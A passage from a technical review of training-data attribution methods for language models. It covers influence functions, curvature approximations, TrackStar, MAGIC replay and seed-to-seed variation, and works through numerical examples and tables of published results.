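Random projection shortens the gradients themselves by multiplying each one by the same random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. The curvature matrix is then small enough to invert directly. However, with an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two nearly unrelated gradients has a random error of about 0.016. This error hardly matters for a text that matches the query closely, but for an essay whose true cosine is 0.005, the estimate may even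 have the wrong sign. Repeating the calculation with another random matrix reveals such cases.

Most of the remaining computation goes into the gradients of the training texts. Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. To reduce this, they sometimes scored only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which is fast but misses passages that make a related point in other words. They also compressed the query gradients enough to keep hundreds in memory, so that they could score the texts for many queries in one pass. A researcher who wants the score of one known essay needs only that essay's gradient, but still has to score other texts to find out whether the result is unusually high.

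Several software libraries now do this work. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one that can store a layer's gradient as two factors, the inputs to the layer and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, the factors hold 4.2 million numbers, while the full gradient holds 16.8 million. The library chooses the more efficient form for each operation without affecting the result. In its developers' own tests on models of up to 110 billion weights, it processed on average 3.2 times as many texts per second as the fastest competing library. Bergson (Quirke and colleagues, 2026), one of the libraries in that comparison, stores full or projected gradients so that later queries can reuse them. Another, Kronfluence, specialises in K-FAC and EK-FAC.

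### Gradient similarity and unit length

The method that needs the least computation leaves out curvature and takes the dot product of the two gradients, $-\nabla m^\top \nabla L(z)$. This predicts how a little more training on the text would change the finished model's margin, assuming plain gradient steps. One such step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$ and therefore the margin by about $-\eta\nabla m^\top\nabla L(z)$. TracIn, a related method, adds up such products over several checkpoints. For language models, leaving out curvature can give poor results. When Grosse and colleagues ranked passages by the plain dot product, the top results had no noticeable relationship to the query.

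Scaling both gradients to unit length turns the score into a cosine, which still ranks the training texts but discards the size of the effect. Doubling the length of either gradient would double the estimated effect without changing the cosine. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A long essay has a gradient of length 8 and a cosine of 0.3 with the query, so the dot product is 2.4. A one-line poll answer has a gradient of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9, so its dot product is 0.45. The poll answer ranks first by cosine, although its estimated effect is less than a fifth of the essay's.

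The score also has the wrong size if the formula omits the factor $1/N$, as in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025). The ranking is unaffected, but the score is $N$ times too large to read as a change in the margin. Averaging a text's loss over its tokens also distorts the size, because a long essay then counts no more than a short one. When training gives every token equal weight, a text's contribution is the sum over its tokens.

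TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025 to trace facts to pretraining data, combines several of these techniques:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{g_q^\top g_z}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}, \qquad g = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The software first divides each entry of the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, the optimiser's estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients. The optimiser is the program that updates the weights during training. The software then applies the random projection $P$ and the correction $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ describes how the entries of the projected gradients vary together. Both gradients receive this correction, so their dot product contains $R^{-1}$ in place of the inverse Hessian. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes TrackStar as a Gauss-Newton method. One can also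 include the queries' gradients in $R$, which reduces the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as the instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". Because the last step scales both gradients to unit length, one can use a TrackStar score of 0.05 to rank an essay against others, but not to calculate a change in the probability of "Yes".

### What the score approximates

Researchers can check influence scores by retraining the model without the text, but early results were discouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested several image classifiers and found that the estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large image collection. The estimates also depended strongly on the test example and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights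 small. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the errors still unclear and re-examined the experiments, including the metrics and procedures used to validate the scores.

The 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues had already offered an explanation, dividing the gap between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts.

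| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the initial weights, and continuing from the finished ones |
| Proximity gap | Continuing freely, and continuing with a penalty for moving away from the finished weights |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing to lower the training loss, and holding the model's existing predictions in place |
| Linearization error | The model's full response to losing the text, and a straight-line estimate of that response |
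| Solver error | The exact straight-line estimate, and the one that an algorithm such as LiSSA finds |

The penalty in the proximity gap is equivalent to damping. Adding $\lambda$ to every curvature has the same effect as adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta^s$ are the finished weights.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts in networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference in every task. In the language model, which had only two layers, the non-convergence gap was the largest. The linearization and solver errors were small, although the linearization error grew sharply when the researchers removed more of the data. They concluded that influence functions estimate something other than retraining, and estimate it well.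 They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$\theta^b(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) - \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$, which replaces the ordinary training loss, is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the new predictions on text $i$ have moved from those of the finished model. The second term lowers the objective when the model predicts $z$ worse, and the third keeps the weights near their present values. The PBRF therefore describes the finished model after it unlearns one text while changing as little else as possible. The finished weights minimize this objective at $\epsilon = 0$ even if training stopped early, so the derivation works again. With $G + \lambda I$ in place of the Hessian, the influence formula gives the exact slope of the PBRF at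 that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as an established alternative.

In their image-classification tests, Bae and colleagues removed one randomly chosen training example at a time, 20 times in all. They correlated the influence estimates with the changes in test loss under three procedures.

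| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continuing from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are compatible with no relationship, so most of the correlations for retraining and for continued training are not evidence of agreement. The correlations with the PBRF are high, but agreement is weaker for the rankings, which determine a top-k list. The rank correlation is 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20, which suggests that a few examples with large effects raise the ordinary correlation.

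A model that had never seen a particular essay would have been in a slightly different state when it learned from each later text, and it might have picked up the same arguments elsewhere. The PBRF describes how the finished model depends on the essay now and includes neither effect, so a good match with the PBRF is no evidence about a retrained model. Bae and colleagues argue that a match is still enough for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples, which don't require the exact result of retraining.

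### How long the prediction holds

Schioppa and colleagues proved that the lack of convexity, meaning that the loss surface isn't a single bowl, matters less than researchers had assumed. If training ends at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has an inverse, then slightly changing one text's weight creates a new such point nearby, and the influence formula correctly locates it. But further training isn't guaranteed to reach that point.

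The underlying problem is that small differences between training runs grow. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and use the same batches, but one counts a single text slightly more or less. After one step their weights differ a little, so the next batch produces slightly different gradients, which widen the difference. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper limit on this divergence that rises exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In their experiments with the language model BERT and an image classifier, the weights did diverge exponentially.

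They then tested how long influence scores stay useful as training continues. For each of 32 training examples, they resumed training from a saved checkpoint with that example's weight reduced. At each step, they compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores computed at the checkpoint. For BERT, which they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the image classifier, it was never as high and also declined. The data order was the same in every comparison, so ordinary variation between seeds cannot explain the result.

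The scores were still useful within that short period. To correct a wrong answer, the researchers relabelled the 50 examples that supported it most and trained for at most 50 steps. This corrected more of BERT's mistakes than the same number of steps with randomly chosen examples. For the image classifier, the gain was only about two percentage points.

Influence scores from a pretrained model are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot made by fine-tuning that model for thousands of steps. One way to address this problem is replay attribution, which follows a text's effect through every recorded step.

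### Language models, layers and tokens

Grosse and colleagues made influence functions practical for large language models in 2023 by using EK-FAC. They checked their scores against the PBRF instead of retraining, both on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and took much less time. They left open how well the PBRF describes what happens in training. They also computed gradients only for the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the model that process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

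A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In their results, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight queries whose scores they plotted. These scores cover every token of a reply, which is often several sentences long. Scores could well be smaller on an answer margin, which cancels whatever the two answers have in common.

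They also found that the scores were oddly sensitive to word order. A passage scored highly only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. When the order was reversed, the score fell almost to zero. An essay that gives its verdict before naming rent caps might therefore get a low score on a query that names rent caps first.

Researchers have since questioned which parts of the model to include. Many use the gradients of only a few layers to save computation. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended the first layers, which turn tokens into numbers. They argued that in other layers, large gradients from different texts cancel out, so those texts receive high scores even though they did not change the weights much. Vitel and Chhabra tested this advice on four language models of up to 7 billion weights. They added errors to the training data, removed the 30% of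 examples with the worst scores, and retrained with ten different seeds. Middle attention layers gave better results than the first layers, and the amount of cancellation in a layer did not reliably predict how useful its scores were.

In the same experiments, combining layers by rank or by votes often worked better than averaging their scores. Ranks and votes discard the size of an effect, so a researcher who wants to measure it cannot use them. The experiments also tested how well scores identify large numbers of bad examples, which is easier than estimating how one sound essay changed one answer.

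Yu and colleagues looked instead at the individual tokens of a text. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. When one document stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked the correct document first for 70% of the queries. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of its 50 top-ranked documents were correct. TRAK, a method based on random projection, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. A contested question presents both difficulties, because many essays make the same case and many unrelated texts are phrased as yes-or-no questions.

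They found that this happened because only a few tokens in each document carried the fact, and averaging over the whole document diluted their effect. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, makes this worse. Its gradient for a token with probability $p$ contains the factor $1-p$, so a token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99 counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. By the end of training, the model often assigns such high probabilities to the tokens that state a well-learned fact. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient lacks that factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with plain gradient similarity, the share of correct documents found rose from 1% to 100%. Across methods and datasets, the gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

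These changes make it easier to find relevant texts, but they move the score further from the leave-one-out effect. Training used the cross-entropy loss, in which the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient from tokens the model already predicts well, and it included every token, even those the modified score omits. A researcher could use the modified score to search for candidate texts, then compute the unmodified score, with its factor $1/N$, for any text whose effect they want to measure.

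## Computing the effect by tracing back through a training run

How much a training text still influences a finished model depends partly on when the model trained on it and which texts came afterwards. The finished weights don't show either, so trajectory-based methods use a record of the training run, including the order of the batches, the learning rates, and the weights at some or all of the steps. The simplest of these methods compare gradients at a few checkpoints, and the most exact differentiate the finished model's answer through every training step.

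### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn in 2020. Each time training uses a text, TracIn estimates the immediate change in the answer margin from the plain gradient product, and it adds up these changes over the run. Doing this at every step would require the weights at every step, so researchers usually settle for a few checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\nabla m(\theta_c)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_c)$$

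Here $\theta_c$ is the weights at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate there. The sum makes most sense when training goes through the data many times, with a checkpoint after each pass. If training uses each text only once, most of the terms refer to moments when the model wasn't training on that text.

TracIn also counts only the immediate change in the margin and ignores what later steps do to it.

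### A training run with two steps

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the model's margin on the rent question is $2\theta$. The learning rate is 0.1, and each batch holds one text.

1. The first step uses an essay in favour of rent caps. The gradient of its loss at $\theta = 0$ is −3, so the weight moves to $0 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.3$, and the margin rises from 0 to 0.6.

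2. The next step uses an article with the loss $2(\theta - 0.8)^2$, whose gradient is $4(\theta - 0.8)$. At 0.3 this gradient is −2, so the weight moves to 0.5 and the margin to 1.0.

If the essay is removed and its step left empty, the article's step starts from a weight of 0. The gradient there is −3.2, so the weight moves to 0.32 and the margin to 0.64. The essay's effect in this run is therefore 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36, which is smaller than the direct push of 0.6 that TracIn measures.

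The later step shrinks the difference because the article pulls the weight towards 0.8, and pulls harder from further away. With a curvature of 4, it multiplies any earlier difference by $1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.6$. Other articles would give other results:

| Curvature of the later text's loss | Factor | Essay's effect on the final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.60 |
| −2 | 1.2 | +0.72 |
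| 15 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

Negative curvature enlarges the difference. With a curvature of 15, the later step overshoots, and the essay in favour of caps lowers the margin.

In a model with many weights, the factors become matrices. If step $s$ used the text and training ended with the weights $\theta_T$, then for plain gradient descent

$$\text{effect}(z) \approx -\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

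where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $t$. Multiplying out these factors step by step is called unrolling.

### SOURCE

Full unrolling takes a lot of computation for a large model. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, approximates it by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

For a single weight with curvature $h$, suppose a text gives the same push at each of the $K$ steps in a segment. What remains of these pushes at the end is proportional to

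$$\eta + \eta(1-\eta h) + \dots + \eta(1-\eta h)^{K-1} = \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

In a long segment with positive curvature, this sum approaches $1/h$, the inverse curvature in the influence formula, as long as the steps don't overshoot too far. The sum and $1/h$ differ when training is short or the loss is nearly flat. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 0.01 and 100 steps, the sum is about 9.5, while $1/h$ is 100, because 100 steps are too few to move the weight far in such a flat direction. SOURCE accounts for this, whereas the influence formula assumes that training has finished.

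### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly instead. They multiply each text's loss by a factor $w$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 when the text is absent. The final margin then depends on these factors, and MAGIC calculates how fast the margin changes as each one moves away from 1. It uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which starts at the end of training and works backwards. In the two-step example:

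1. The margin is $2\theta$, so its sensitivity to the final weight is 2.

2. At the article's step, the article pushed the weight up by 0.2, so its score is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The same step multiplies earlier differences by 0.6, so the margin's sensitivity to the weight before that step is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

3. At the essay's step, the essay pushed the weight up by 0.3, so its score is $1.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$.

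One backward pass scores every text in the run for one query. If a text appears several times, its score is the sum of its contributions from each appearance. For optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, REPLAY tracks those averages along with the weights.

In the example, each score equals the effect of removing that text alone. The scores add up to 0.76, but removing both texts changes the margin by 1.0, leaving it at 0. How far the article moves the weight depends on where the essay left it, and adding separate scores leaves out this interaction.

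### Validation against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining. For each subset, they predicted the change in the model's loss on a test example by summing the scores of the removed items. They then calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across subsets. Every retrained model used the same initialization and data order as the original.

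With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The researchers fine-tuned only a small set of weights added to Gemma-2B, using roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and replies. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of EK-FAC and TRAK needed rescaling to fit on the same plot. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, as expected for a method that ignores interactions between training examples.

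Two later studies repeated this kind of test. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retrained 300 models for each share of data removed. Ilyas also worked on that study, so it is not fully independent. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and scored 512-token blocks over short stretches of training.

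| Study | Model and training | Share removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning on instructions | 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-weight language model, fine-tuning on stories | 1% or 5% | above 0.99 |
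| Lee and colleagues | 152-million-weight language model, four stretches of 100 steps | 1% | 0.86 to 0.99 |

### Accuracy within a run and agreement between runs

An LDS near 1 means that the scores correctly predict what removing data would have done in that run, with its initialization and data order held fixed, but another run could give different scores. In the made-up table of four seeds at the start, the essay's effect was +0.43 under seed 1 and −0.29 under seed 2. A perfect replay method would return each figure for its own run, and a test within that run would confirm it.

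Ilyas and Engstrom explain the difference by splitting the expected error of a prediction about a newly trained model into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over all seeds. The other is the variance of the outcomes around that average, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed and the order removes this variance, so a perfect score becomes possible, but it also changes the target from the average effect to the effect in one run. Methods that estimate the average effect, such as TRAK with several models, score low in this test partly because they have a different target.

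In experiments by Lee and colleagues, rankings of blocks predicted the results of retraining well within a run, but rankings of the same blocks under different seeds, batch sizes or optimiser settings had correlations of at most 0.09 with each other.

These tests also removed many items at once, 500 images for ResNet-9 and 256 blocks of text for Lee and colleagues. Chen and colleagues show that when two sets of scores are summed over random subsets, the sums correlate exactly as strongly as the individual scores. So if effects roughly add up, an LDS of 0.97 implies a similar correlation for single texts. The typical error would still be about a quarter of the spread of the true effects, so a score near zero may have the wrong sign.

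Single effects can also be too small to check by retraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, once the model could solve most of the arithmetic test problems, removing 256 blocks changed its loss on them by about 0.000006. If the blocks act independently, one block would typically account for a sixteenth of that change, or about 0.0000004, but the software could measure the loss only to within about 0.000001.

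### Long runs

The exact derivative can become useless over a long run. Lee and colleagues tried to trace back through all 30,518 steps of training a model with 86 million weights. The sensitivity that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, growth of 0.4% per step multiplies a number by more than $10^{52}$, but the usual 32-bit format can hold numbers only up to about $3 \times 10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score.

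Capping the sensitivity at each step made every score finite, but the scores hardly predicted the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 under two seeds, with only 12 subsets each, and neither was distinguishable from chance. The LDS was much higher over the shortest stretch of training. With 256 blocks per step and the same size of model, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

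These limits depend on the set-up. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test, ResNet-9 trained for about 600 steps and still reached 0.96. Batch size matters too, and Lee and colleagues did not fully separate its effect from that of step count. A researcher therefore has to repeat the retraining test for each new set-up.

### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues studied the errors of methods based on the unrolling formula above. They removed one text at a time from the step that used it, then completed the run. This tests single texts more directly than the LDS does, although they removed only 50 texts for each language model. They divided the errors into three groups.

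*Mismatch with the training procedure.* The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to compute each update. Removing a text changes both averages, which directly affects later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks the weights and both averages together. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects.

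| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The formula needs to match the optimiser used in training. When the researchers trained small image classifiers with plain gradient descent, the plain formula was much more accurate than the AdamW formula.

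The straight-line approximation was exact in the two-step example because the article's curvature was the same everywhere. Suppose the curvature instead rises steadily from 0 at $\theta = 0$ to 3 at $\theta = 0.3$. The formula uses the value at 0.3 and gives the essay an effect of $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. The true effect is 0.51, because the average curvature between the two starting points is only 1.5. Such errors grow with the learning rate and accumulate over the remaining steps. For GPT-2 at the higher learning rate, with longer passages than in the table, doubling the number of training passages lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. In small image classifiers, however, estimates for data used just before the end of training were almost perfect at every learning rate tested.

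*Numerical noise.* Rounding and slight differences between repeated calculations on graphics processors had little effect in these experiments.

Lowering the learning rate improves the scores, but it also produces a different model. It is more practical to estimate each score's error, which Deng and colleagues do from the original run without retraining. In small image classifiers, the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual errors in the estimated weights was between 0.83 and 0.89, so the estimates can show which scores to distrust. When Deng and colleagues used scores to choose training data, looking only a few steps ahead worked at least as well as tracing effects through a whole run, because less error had built up.

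They did not test MAGIC. Their method approximates the Hessian and, to save memory, tracks only a random selection of the weights, while MAGIC does neither. But MAGIC also relies on a straight-line approximation. Nobody has established how much of its higher accuracy comes from exact derivatives and how much from smoother training.

### What replay requires

REPLAY needs the model's state at every step to work backwards, but storing every state would take far too much space. Instead, it stores only a few checkpoints and reruns the steps between them, as *GUILD* (2026) explains. In a run of 10,000 steps, for example, saving every hundredth state and rerunning one stretch of 100 steps at a time means holding about 200 states instead of 10,000. REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly, so the number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. According to *Optimizing ML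 Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the algorithm, REPLAY can handle models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps.

In practice, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new replay for each query, while the other methods need little extra computation, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage after roughly 20 to 100 queries.

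Chen and colleagues note that one replay can also score a weighted combination of queries. A margin averaged over twenty balanced prompts therefore needs one replay, and control queries on the same subject need one additional replay. Scoring each of the twenty prompts separately would take twenty. Estimating individual scores from fewer replays than queries loses much of the accuracy. When Chen and colleagues did this for 500 queries with 50 replays, their best method reached an LDS of 0.34 for images and 0.39 for the language model.

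Tracing back through a training run requires deterministic training, so that rerunning a stretch of it reproduces the original states. The developer must save the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. An outsider who has only the released weights cannot use the method.

Training should be smooth, meaning that if counting a text 1% more changes the margin by a certain amount, counting it 2% more changes it by about twice that amount. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures don't behave this way. To make language model training smoother, they add a small constant under the square root in Adam's update rule. Another remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and trace back only to that point, but this ignores the effects of all texts used before it. Smoothing can also interfere with learning.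 When Lee and colleagues tried larger constants to stabilise their full run, the model failed to learn arithmetic at all.

### When to use replay

Replay is worth the extra computation when the question is about one particular model, the developer can repeat the run exactly, and there are many texts to score but only a few queries. Fine-tuning often meets these conditions, and most of the successful tests with language models used it. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck also chose MAGIC for their study of Wikipedia edits. In these cases, a score from a single checkpoint can be badly wrong. On the same retrained models, Lee and colleagues found an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 for plain gradient products at one checkpoint, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. They did not test stronger methods such as TrackStar, and their attempt to run SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit.

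A score computed from the final checkpoint is the practical choice when only the weights and training data are available, when there are hundreds of queries, or when the aim is to find candidate texts in a large collection. It is also the fallback for a long pretraining run, though its accuracy there is just as uncertain.

Retraining without one known essay takes about one training run, which is less compute than a single replay, and the resulting model can be used for any number of queries. Another option is to differentiate forwards through training instead of backwards. In the two-step example, multiplying the essay's push of 0.3 on the weight by 0.6 at the article's step gives 0.18. Multiplying 0.18 by the gradient of any margin gives the essay's effect on that margin, so one forward pass through training covers every query about that essay.

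## How much scores change with the seed and the order of the data

An influence score comes from one training run, and another run on the same data can give a different score. When Lee and colleagues replayed short stretches of training, their rankings of the same blocks of text hardly correlated between seeds. To measure this variation for a particular model, query and attribution method, a researcher can train the model several times on the same texts, changing one source of randomness at a time, and compare the scores.

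### A repeat test

The test starts from a baseline run with a known initialization and data order.

| Runs | Initialization | Data order | Source of any difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Same | Same | Hardware and software noise |
| New initialization | New | Same | Initialization, plus that noise |
| New order | Same | New | Data order, plus that noise |
| Both new | New | New | Everything that differs between independent runs |

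The test takes 11 training runs, made up of the baseline, one exact rerun, and three runs of each of the other three kinds. Each group of three, together with the baseline, gives six pairs to compare.

The training texts, batch size, learning rate, prompts, damping and random projection should stay the same in every run. For runs that change the order of the data, the software should pack documents into sequences before shuffling, unlike the Pythia software, so that every run trains on the same sequences.

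Studies that report results "over several seeds" can vary different things, so it also helps to check what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It did not affect the shuffling, so all three runs used the same batches in the same order. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 with seeds that set the data order and dropout but left the starting weights unchanged.

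The exact rerun matters because graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and the order affects rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Training can greatly magnify such differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight by the smallest amount 32-bit numbers allow, in an otherwise identical run, produced a substantially different model.

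In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that the accuracy of their image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.020 across runs with fixed seeds and 0.027 across runs with different seeds. Hardware noise alone could therefore account for more than half of the variance. Deterministic software settings can remove this noise on one type of graphics processor, but not between types, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), so all the runs in a test should use the same type. If an exact rerun still changes the scores, the other comparisons should use the agreement between exact reruns as their baseline, rather than perfect agreement.

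### What varies in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained weights, but the data order and dropout can still vary. So can the initial values of any weights the developer adds, such as a new output layer or a LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen model).

Fine-tuned models can differ a great deal on individual questions, even though their pretrained weights should be well past the early "chaotic" phase of training. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny disturbances reliably push runs apart in that phase, and that this effect fades quickly. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two fine-tuning seeds that both reach 60% accuracy but share only 20% of their predictions, the lowest overlap possible at that accuracy. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*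 (2026) cites earlier work on BERT in which both the initialization of new weights and the data order contributed to such variation.

Random variation can also look like an effect of the data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions about images. Under the original seed, the error fell from 0.049 to 0.035 when the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 items. The paper repeated the comparison under three new seeds, which varied the adapter's initialization, the data order and dropout, and the error changed by −0.001, +0.005 and −0.001.

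If the essay was in the pretraining data, repeating only the fine-tuning leaves out the variation that arises in pretraining. A full repeat test needs several pretrained models, which few researchers can afford to train, so public collections such as PolyPythias are valuable.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a researcher has scored the same $n$ texts in two runs, with scores $a_i$ and $b_i$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

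$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a few texts with extreme scores can dominate it. The Spearman correlation avoids this by using ranks instead of scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between a text's two ranks and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

These made-up scores for five texts show how the measures can differ.

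| Text | Score in run 1 | Rank in run 1 | Score in run 2 | Rank in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.09 | 1 | +0.06 | 2 |
| B | +0.07 | 2 | +0.08 | 1 |
| C | +0.02 | 3 | −0.05 | 5 |
| D | −0.01 | 4 | +0.01 | 3 |
| E | −0.04 | 5 | −0.02 | 4 |

The squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1. They add up to 8, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. The Pearson correlation is 0.74. The most influential text differs between the runs, and text C falls from third place to last. With only five texts, a Spearman correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement, because two random rankings would match at least this well 17.5% of the time.

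Top-k overlap is the share of texts that appear in both top-k lists. In the example it is 0% for the top text, 100% for the top two and 67% for the top three. Two random lists of $k$ texts drawn from $n$ overlap by $k/n$ on average, which is 20%, 40% and 60% in the example. With 10,000 texts and lists of ten, the chance level is 0.1%, so even two shared texts are far more than expected by chance. Some studies, including the one by Panda and colleagues, report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared texts by the number of distinct texts across both lists. Two top-ten lists with five texts in common have an overlap of 50% but a Jaccard index of 0.33.

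Sign agreement is the share of texts that push the answer in the same direction in both runs. It is 60% here because texts C and D change sign. Unrelated scores would agree on the sign 50% of the time if positive and negative scores were equally common, but 82% of the time if 90% of the scores were positive in both runs.

Researchers should report more than one measure because the measures capture different things. When Habibi and colleagues refitted their statistical model of refusal to different samples of prompts, the list of top features changed considerably, but 77% to 80% of the feature weights kept their sign.

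All these measures describe a list of texts, so a reader interested in one essay also needs that essay's score from each run. If the score's sign were random, four runs would all agree on it one time in eight, so four matching signs are weak evidence of a consistent direction.

### Early tests on image classifiers

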